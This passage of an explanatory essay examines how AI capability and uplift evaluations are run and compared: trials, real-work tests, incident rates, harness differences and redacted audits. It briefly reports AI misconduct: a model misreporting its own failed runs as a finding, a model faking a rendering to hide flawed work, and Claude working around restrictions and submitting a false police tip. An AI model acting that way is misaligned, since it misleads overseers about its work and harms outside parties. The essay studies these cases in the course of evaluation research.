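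*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the search for statistical power. It argues, after test runs with volunteers, that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes or no. Detailed description is valuable because without it, nobody would know that Active Site's participants received wrong DNA sequences from the models. But description alone can't establish whether people did better or worse than they would have done without AI. Participants and observers can easily get this wrong, as the developers did when they mistakenly believed they had saved time.

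### Correlates of uplift

Trials of this size can't keep pace with new models. One of the Active Site trial's organisers reports, in an account published by METR (2026), that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing training. The organiser recommends running a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. SecureBio's proposed "correlates of uplift" would similarly use benchmark results in place of trials.

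Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can finish years earlier if researchers measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. But a surrogate can mislead them about a treatment even if it predicts the outcome well in untreated patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial more patients then died on the drugs than on a placebo. For a surrogate to be good, treatments that improve it must also improve the outcome, and by a predictable amount.

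For AI, the equivalent test needs several models. Researchers would measure each model's uplift $U_j$ in a trial and its score $S_j$ on benchmark items that match the trial's tasks, and then fit a line:

$$U_j = a + b\,S_j + e_j$$

The benchmark is a useful correlate if the errors $e_j$ are small. To validate it properly, evaluators would predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark score and publish the prediction before running the trial. The new model should be stronger than those used to fit the line, because evaluators would use the correlate to predict the uplift of stronger models.

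Active Site's data suggest one such prediction. If wrong DNA sequences were the main obstacle in the cloning task, a model that passes benchmark items on sequence design should raise novices' success at cloning. If it doesn't, the main obstacle was something else, and the items are a poor correlate of that success.

The main difficulty is that each trial gives only one rough point on the line. With 196 people in each arm, the 95% interval around a ten-point gain extends seven points either way, so three or four models would not be enough unless their effects were very different. Testing several models in one trial would help. According to the METR account, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and most such costs are fixed. Each extra model would still need enough participants of its own.

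The closest thing to an existing test gave discouraging results. Bean and colleagues scored their three models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their ten cases. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a case, while fewer than 20% of its users' answers on that case were right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on each case were unrelated to real people's results.

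This doesn't refute SecureBio's proposal, because Bean and colleagues mostly compared cases rather than models, and the exam questions weren't based on failures observed in a trial. But it does show that a benchmark on the right topic isn't enough. A better benchmark for medical advice might use the incomplete first messages that participants wrote and score whether the model asks for the missing symptoms.

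Relying on benchmarks between trials also assumes that mistakes can be corrected later. If a trial shows that a model helps novices more than its benchmark scores suggested, the developer can tighten the safeguards on the version it runs on its own servers, but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

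## Real work, deployed systems and incidents

Evaluators who can't run a randomised trial can still get closer to actual use than a benchmark does. They can give a model complete pieces of real work, study a system people already use, or investigate cases where something went wrong.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains why. Benchmarks favour clean tasks that a computer can mark, and models had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, while AI's economic effects remained small. (This gap is weak evidence against GDPval, since companies may just be slow to adopt AI.) The article's author spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each of three parts of his job, and they failed at all three. After giving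 one model about forty comments on a draft article, he would still rather have rewritten it from scratch. However, he chose the tasks and judged the results himself.

Epoch has since made the test larger and more systematic. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got a workspace and about as much context as a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no human help.

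*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI work by the share of items it meets on the rubric that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the work, because the missing items may be the hardest and someone has to find the mistakes before fixing them.

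*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

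The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from few tasks. Suppose there were 11, as in October, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The standard error of the average gap would be $20/\sqrt{11}$, or 6 points, and the 95% margin would be about 13 points, using a multiplier of 2.23 instead of 1.96 because there are so few tasks. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the margin would be 20 points and the gap could be due to chance. Other tests of professional work may also rank the models differently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, though Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Epoch's result is a good reason to doubt that models with equal index scores are equally useful, but a weaker reason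 to think that Fable is better at office work in general.

No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks, too. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, only tasks that it can't do will remain. Removing the chart task had little effect on the average score, since a perfect score on a twelfth task would have raised it from 65% to about 68%.

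### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the index's 240 projects, which came from 358 verified freelancers and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety compare each AI result with the work a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

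The best agent, Manus, reached 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, according to Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 16.1%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result thus rose from six projects to about 99 in 13 months. The 95% margin on the latest figure is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the rise. Better tools may explain some of it, because the evaluators began running models in the software that developers use every day and also let them operate graphical programs.

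The index counts every project equally, whatever its price. Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, gives a median price of $200 and a median working time of about 11.5 hours. The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, so a minority of expensive projects accounts for most of the money. If the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed were the cheapest ones, they would be worth at most $19,800, or 14% of the total. The true share is probably higher, but the automation rate alone isn't enough to calculate it.

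Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief and a price. In many other jobs, an employee often has to work out what the brief should have been, or remember why a client rejected something similar last year. This difference may help explain why Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41% of freelance projects but met the standard on none of Epoch's tasks. The standards also differ. A project passes the index if it is as good as one professional's work, while an Epoch task must meet every item on a rubric.

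Human graders make both tests expensive, but AI graders are not yet a good substitute. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge's scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8, although the judge ranked the models correctly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building when its 3D model was flawed. A grader had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. Epoch similarly found that AI models preferred their own output to better human work.

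### Simulated patients

A mistake on a real medical case could injure the patient, so researchers often start with simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

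Asking for information step by step is closer to practice than reading a complete summary and choosing an answer. But the simulated patient's answers come from an orderly case file. In the version of the study Microsoft posted in 2025, one language model released findings from the file on request and another graded the diagnoses. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, which is one reason the models in Bean and colleagues' trial did worse with people than with complete cases.

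Medical journals publish cases because they are instructive, and nearly always because the patient had something unusual. A test built from these cases also can't show how often a system suggests a rare disease for people who don't have it. Suppose that two of every 1,000 emergency patients with a headache have a certain rare condition, and that a system suggests it for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The system would score 90% on a test set made up entirely of patients with the condition. But among 1,000 emergency patients with a headache, it would suggest the condition for about 52, of whom only about two would have it.

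The emergency cases partly address this objection, and the AI's lead shrinks on them from 47 points to 33. Comparing the AI with generalists working alone also understates how well a hospital would do, because a generalist with a baffling patient can call a specialist. The study is strong evidence that the system can reason from a case file better than a generalist working alone. A trial in real clinics would be needed to show whether patients would recover sooner.

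### Usage logs, field studies and monitoring

A system in use produces evidence that no simulation can, but much of it is hard to interpret. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compiles difficulties with monitoring from 87 papers and three workshops that included about 200 outside experts. It is a good guide to the problems practitioners notice, but it doesn't measure how common or serious they are.

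Usage logs record what people asked a system and how it responded. They cover far more people than any trial and can reveal uses the developer didn't expect. But they rarely show why someone made a request or what they did with the answer. They also miss employees who use a chatbot through a personal account. Patterns in one company's logs may not hold for another product with different users.

Field studies fill some of these gaps. Researchers go to a workplace, watch people use the system and ask them about it, so they can see, for example, when an employee quietly corrects the AI's mistakes before passing the work on. But these studies cover few sites and take time to arrange. One workshop participant complained that approval can take months even for studies exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

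Monitoring means measuring a deployed system repeatedly, for instance to see whether its accuracy is falling. This requires a starting level to compare with and a way to know the right answers. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. For example, a bank may not learn for years whether the loans an AI system approved were good.

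Even accurate records can mislead if people choose whether to use the system. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to 1,000 employees, who each make one request a month. It succeeds on 80% of requests from the 400 who do routine work and 40% of requests from the 600 who do complex work. By the sixth month, three quarters of the employees with complex work have stopped using it. The overall success rate has risen from 56% to about 69%, although the assistant is no better at either kind of work.

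| | Routine work | Complex work | Success rate in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 320 of 400 requests succeed | 240 of 600 requests succeed | 56% |
| Sixth month | 320 of 400 requests succeed | 60 of 150 requests succeed | 69% |

The logs show a gain of 13 points, although the assistant is no better than before. If a manager took the 69% at face value and made the assistant compulsory, the rate would fall back to 56%. The company could discover the mistake by separating the two kinds of work or by counting the people who stopped using the assistant. But it can separate only the groups it knows about. If the employees who kept using the assistant were better at writing prompts, the logs might contain nothing to identify them. The randomised designs used in uplift studies therefore remain valuable after a system is in use.

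Feedback forms often have the opposite bias. Workshop participants said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. If 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, but only 5% of them respond compared with 30% of the dissatisfied users, the company will receive 40 favourable responses and 60 complaints. Anyone reading these responses would conclude that most users dislike the product.

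### Incidents without a denominator

An incident is a case in which an AI system caused harm or did something it should not have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

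One confirmed case proves that a model can contact the police during a test, so the tip would refute any safety argument that assumed Claude never would. Anthropic judged the impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a decision that didn't require knowing how often such incidents happen.

Estimating the rate of an incident requires a denominator, the number of times it could have happened. The choice of denominator can greatly change the estimate. Anthropic's two searches for cases of Claude breaking into other organisations' systems give rates of one in 47,000 transcripts and one in 120 million. Both figures are correct, but Claude probably had little opportunity to break into anything in most of the transcripts in the larger search. A company about to give an agent internet access would want the rate among runs with such access.

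The statement that Claude worked around a restriction in most cases describes the incidents that Anthropic found, not every occasion on which Claude met a restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude meets 100,000 restrictions and works around 20, and that investigators find those 20 cases and ten incidents of other kinds. Claude would have worked around a restriction in two thirds of the incidents, but would have worked around only one in 5,000 of the restrictions it met.

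The count of incidents is uncertain as well. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the false tip was marked as spam and that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. If Anthropic had not investigated, the police might never have learned that an AI had sent it. Rao and colleagues add that companies have few incentives to report incidents, that public databases each use their own criteria, and that monitoring depends heavily on what reaches the news. Some harms are never counted as incidents because they are spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody notices their own share.

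A rise in reports is therefore poor evidence that a system is getting more dangerous. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reports per use has fallen by a third. If journalists have also become more interested in incidents, the true rate may have fallen further.

### Whether AI made the difference

Evaluators can tell from the record of the run whether Claude submitted the police tip, but it is harder to tell why it happened. The model chose to submit the form, but the test gave it access to a live website, and another model might have done the same. To separate these causes, evaluators could build a copy of the website and run the task several hundred times with different models and instructions. They could then also calculate how often models submit the tip, which they can't do now because the number of runs is missing.

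Attribution is much harder when a person uses AI to do harm, because the person might have succeeded anyway. Let $r_1$ be the success rate of such people with AI and $r_0$ the rate the same people would have had without it. If AI never turns a success into a failure, the share of successes that would not have happened without AI is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

If AI doubles the success rate, half of the people who succeed with it would have succeeded without it. The pooled estimate for a typical task in Active Site's laboratory trial was a 1.4-fold increase, which means about 71% would have succeeded without it. An investigator with a single case usually can't tell whether the person would have succeeded without AI. Chat logs can prove that an attacker asked a model for help, but not that the attacker needed the answers.

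SecureBio expects that the first people to use AI in a biological attack will already be nearly capable of one, which would make this worse. If such people had a 40% chance of success without AI and 50% with it, only one in five of their successes would be due to AI. The same model might help beginners far more, but their attempts would mostly fail, and investigators seldom learn of failed attempts.

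## Comparing scores from different papers and developers

Most people who compare AI models use published scores rather than testing the models themselves. They take one model's score from its developer's announcement and another's from a research paper or a leaderboard (a public ranking of models). Even when both scores are for the same benchmark, the tests may have differed in important ways.

### Three ways to mark one exam

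In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% on the MMLU exam in a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, far below the score in Meta's own paper. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options per question, so the margin of error on each score is less than one point. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company looked for the cause of the gap by running eight models through three programs that administer MMLU.

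| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed only slightly, but the programs determined the model's answer in different ways. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The original program, from the University of California, Berkeley, compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter. HELM, from Stanford University, took the most probable of all tokens and marked the model wrong if it wasn't the correct letter. The leaderboard used a program from the research group EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

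EleutherAI's method lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX's by about 7, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. The method also moved Falcon 40B from third place to first. EleutherAI's harness has since changed to match the original program, so even "MMLU on the EleutherAI harness" is ambiguous without a version number.

### Other settings that change a score

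Developers also choose how to prompt a model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticises them for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, and cites Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in 2023 as an example. In the announcement, Google compared a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two scores came from different methods. Gemini's method generates 32 chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer if enough of them agree, while GPT-4 was given a prompt with five worked examples. Google's technical report also gives fairer comparisons, which use the same method for both models. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with the 32-chain method, and GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with five examples.

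Sampling settings such as the temperature also affect scores, as the repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified showed. So does the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write before it answers. The harness usually marks an item wrong if the model reaches this limit before answering, so a low score may be due to a low limit. The scoring rule can have an even larger effect. An agent may solve far more problems at least once in five attempts than it solves on average in a single attempt, and a careless reader could treat either number as the agent's score.

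A test may also come in several versions. MATH-500, for example, is a selection of 500 problems from the much larger MATH benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found three organisations reporting scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The margin of error on 500 problems is about 3 percentage points at the lower score, so differences in set-up are a much better explanation for the spread than chance.

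### One loss and two perplexities

Sometimes even the model's output is identical and only the arithmetic differs. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give an example based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Adding up the losses over the whole text gives a total $L$. Researchers then divide by the length of the text, which they can count in tokens or in words:

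$$\text{PPL}_{\text{token}} = e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}} \qquad \text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$$

Suppose a model's software splits a 1,000-word text into 1,280 tokens, and the model's total loss on the text is 2,174. The perplexity per token is $e^{2174/1280}$, or 5.47, and the perplexity per word is $e^{2174/1000}$, or 8.79. These match the values Batzner and colleagues report for the model Llama-2-7B on a set of Wikipedia articles.

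Researchers compress models to make them cheaper to run, and use perplexity to check how much this damages them. If a researcher took the original model's score of 5.47 from one paper, then measured the compressed model at 8.79 with another program, they would think compression had badly harmed the model. But compression would have had no effect, because the original model would also score 8.79 with that program.

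Even when two models are scored with the same formula, comparing their perplexity per token can be misleading if they split the same words into different numbers of tokens. OPT-6.7B, an older model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Llama-2-7B looks 50% better than OPT-6.7B per token but only 28% better per word. The comparison per word is fairer because both models had to predict the same words.

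### Repeating a published test

Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce HELM's published results. They ran three small open models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores item by item, which gave 42 comparisons. Three of these, all from a benchmark about matching product listings, could not be made because none of the 1,000 questions were the same, even though the item numbers all matched. An update to a common data-handling library had changed the order of the rows in a table, so the same random seed picked different products. Someone who matched the results by item number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

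On a reasoning benchmark, the published records showed empty answers and scores of zero for a model called Pythia. The model had written answers, but each began with a line break, and the harness was set to cut off the text at the first line break. In the new run, which used different software to run the model, Pythia's scores were low but above zero.

A third benchmark, on factual knowledge, used a high temperature. The old and new scores agreed on about 92% of items for all three models, which is what random variation would produce. Such high agreement provides little reassurance when a model is usually wrong. If a model has a 4% chance of answering each item correctly, two independent runs will agree on about 92% of items, nearly always because both answers are wrong.

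### The scaffold as part of the system

An agent's score measures the model and scaffold together. Batzner and colleagues illustrate this with results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of scientific papers.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model scored 9 points lower than the older one with CORE-Agent, but 36 points higher with Claude Code. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so the 9-point gap is only four tasks and could easily be chance. The 36-point gap is 16 tasks, which chance can't plausibly explain. A reader who knew only the CORE-Agent scores could have concluded that the newer model was no improvement, when the scaffold was lowering its score.

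Two scaffolds can also reach the same accuracy at different costs. On another benchmark, CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both Codex and OpenClaw, but the average task cost $0.70 with Codex and $1.00 with OpenClaw. With a third scaffold, it scored 36.6% at $2.30 per task. A company choosing between agents would want to know about these differences, but a table of accuracy scores by model would not show them.

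### An audit of published results

These problems would be easier to solve if evaluators published their settings. Reuel and colleagues checked how often they do, using 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They based their checklist of fields partly on a literature review. The audit's main percentages have different denominators, which are easy to confuse.

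| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field needed for a re-run is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reports a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Reported scores diverge beyond the threshold, counted by pair | 7.2% | The 1.8% of pairs with several reporters, or about 900 |
| Reported scores diverge beyond the threshold, counted by metric group | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

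For an ordinary benchmark, the audit requires only the temperature and the limit on output length. For agents, it also requires the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. A result can meet these minimal requirements and still be impossible to reproduce. But the audit covers only what reached a shared database, so it may have missed settings that some developers stated on a web page the database's software didn't read. Some hosted reasoning models also don't let users set a temperature. The 96.5% is therefore good evidence that a reader of public results usually can't find the settings in one place, but weaker evidence that nobody wrote them down.

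The finding about single reporters is probably more important, because 98.2% of the pairs have no second score that could reveal a mistake in the first.

The last two rows seem to contradict each other because they measure different things, although Reuel and colleagues call them equivalent. A metric group collects the scores that several organisations report for the same model, benchmark and metric. Of the 181 groups, 94 diverged. At most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs can contain a metric group. The other 700 or more apparently had no comparable scores, perhaps because the organisations used different metrics, but the 7.2% figure includes them as if their scores had agreed. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often scores diverge when they can be compared. However, it comes from a small set of models and benchmarks that attracted attention from several organisations, and the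 rate for other results could be quite different.

The audit counts scores as divergent if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points for a percentage. This threshold ignores sampling error. Suppose two organisations give the same model the same 30 questions with the same settings, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 70% of the time. On a test with 5,000 such questions, a gap of 3 points would be strong evidence of a difference in set-up, but the audit would not count it as divergent.

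Some scores listed under the same model name may differ because they come from different models. The audit lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested models of very different sizes.

### First-party and third-party scores

A first-party result comes from the model's developer, and a third-party result comes from someone independent of the developer. Reuel and colleagues found both kinds of result for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The third-party reports included an average of 16.6% of the basic fields needed for a re-run, while the developers' reports included none. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Independent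 results would be particularly useful for agent benchmarks because agent scores depend heavily on the scaffold.

A third-party score may be no more accurate than the developer's own. The developer knows which prompts and settings suit its model, while an outsider using a standard harness may elicit less of the model's capability, as apparently happened when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested with CORE-Agent. When the two scores disagree, the developer's may be too high because of favourable choices, and the outsider's may be too low because of poor elicitation. For a claim about danger, the lower score may be more misleading because it can understate what the model is able to do.

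Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. Each developer has an 87% chance of seeing its own model lead on at least eight. A table of eight such benchmarks would contain no false numbers, but it would be almost worthless as evidence that the model is better, because the developer could probably have produced one without having a better model.

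### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines a related kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate the models. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could privately test many variants of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4.

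Choosing the highest of many scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good model variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that tests only one variant doesn't get this advantage, and readers can't correct for it unless they know how many variants the company tested.

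LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases, which prevents companies from reporting their highest test score. It also objected that simulations in the paper treated all variants as equally good, when in reality some are better than others and a company that picks the best one has improved its product.

Both sides have a point, because how much of a winner's lead lasts depends on which votes count. The 20-point bonus in the example disappears if the rating after release uses only new votes, but if it also includes the votes the developer used to choose the model, some of the bonus remains until enough new votes arrive. Even a rating from new votes alone is weaker evidence about anything other than pleasing the site's users, such as accuracy, because the developer selected the model for pleasing them.

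Llama 4 exposed a gap in the rule about released models. The Llama 4 Maverick model that reached second place on LMArena was an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that the public could not download. LMArena later added the public version, which ranked 32nd.

Singh and colleagues also argue that unequal access to the site's data gives some companies an advantage. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 openly available models shared 29.7%. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate by up to 112% in relative terms. LMArena pointed out that this gain was on an automated test that imitates the Arena with an AI judge. The experiment is fair evidence that the data help with questions like those on the site, but it can't show how many rating points any company gained. Several of the paper's authors worked for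 Cohere, whose models compete on the site. That is a reason to check their assumptions, but it doesn't affect the count of 27 variants.

### Independent access and redacted evidence

An independent evaluator can avoid many of these problems by looking at a developer's internal data. The research organisation METR did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

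METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimated factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes several unreleased models in METR's data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone with only public scores could more easily have argued that one strong model explained the jump.

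METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. "Below 2" and "about 2" both describe 1.97 accurately, but they give readers different impressions, and METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Access had affected METR's conclusions before. For example, in its October review, unpublished examples lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

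Secrecy prevents other people from checking the result. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument for keeping the details from competitors, but not for withholding them from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality.

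The conclusion needs checking because it depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from how the index measured older models. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An outside reader has little way to decide between these explanations.

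Other public evidence is weaker. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Software developers in METR's randomised trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so self-reports like these are weak evidence.

For a reader, the strength of the redacted evidence is limited by how reliably METR interprets it. As an invented example, suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. METR's report of a doubling would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, even if a perfect analysis of the hidden data would give a ratio of 100. A second, equally reliable evaluator who independently reached the same verdict could raise the combined ratio to as much as 16.

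The terms of access have improved. In an earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw without anyone finding out, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, though readers still cannot see that material.

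### Remedies

One remedy is a shared format for results, such as the one Batzner and colleagues describe in *Every Eval Ever*. It records who ran a test, which model and harness they used, the settings, and what the score means, such as whether a lower number is better. Software converts results from popular harnesses into this format. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats. It includes conflicting results, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores can appear, each with the name of its harness.

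A shared format can't supply information that nobody recorded. The platform that ran the model is unknown for 98% of the results in the collection. A few large sources that omit it account for most of those results, and if each of the 31 formats counts equally, the average reporting rate is 27%. The records also showed that Pythia's published answers were blank, but finding out why required older files from HELM. The format is most useful when evaluators include the answers to individual items, which allow paired comparisons and can reveal faults that an average hides.

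Reuel and colleagues also warn that a developer could advertise a complete report as proof of a good evaluation, even though a badly designed test can be thoroughly documented.

STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting developers' tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to elicit the ability being tested, how people perform on the test, and how the results affected their conclusions. These details are useful for assessing safety claims, especially the details about elicitation. But STREAM was written only for model reports in this area of risk, and two developers could follow it fully while running different tests.

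NIST's AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models published in January 2026, covers a wider range of tests. It gives advice on choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. This advice can prevent mistakes, which a reporting format can't do. However, the guide is voluntary, and a developer that benefits from an unclear comparison has little reason to follow it.

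Even with these remedies, evaluators have to decide whether to give two models identical settings. Using the same scaffold for both isolates the effect of the model, but the scaffold may suit one model much better than the other. Letting each developer use its best scaffold is closer to what customers will get, but the scores then reflect the developer's effort and spending as well as the model's ability. Either choice is reasonable if evaluators state which one they made and allow similar effort for each model.

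### A short test for two scores

A reader with two scores can ask five questions:

1. Do the scores belong to the exact models in question, including their version, size and reasoning budget?
2. Did both models answer the same items, from the same version of the benchmark?
3. Did they have the same prompts, tools and scaffold, or else similar efforts to find the best ones for each?
4. Did the evaluators turn answers into scores by the same rule, with the same number of attempts?
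5. Is the gap too large for chance and for selection among several variants, runs or benchmarks to explain?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no or unknown, the scores can't establish which model is better unless the gap is far larger than such differences in set-up usually produce. Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 fails the third and fourth questions, and its 3.6-point gap was smaller than the 6.3 points Gemini gained from the change of method. For ordinary benchmarks, running both models again may be easier than searching for the missing settings. Batzner and colleagues estimate that this costs on average no more than about $1.60 per model and benchmark, even with an expensive model, though agent tests and long reasoning cost far more.

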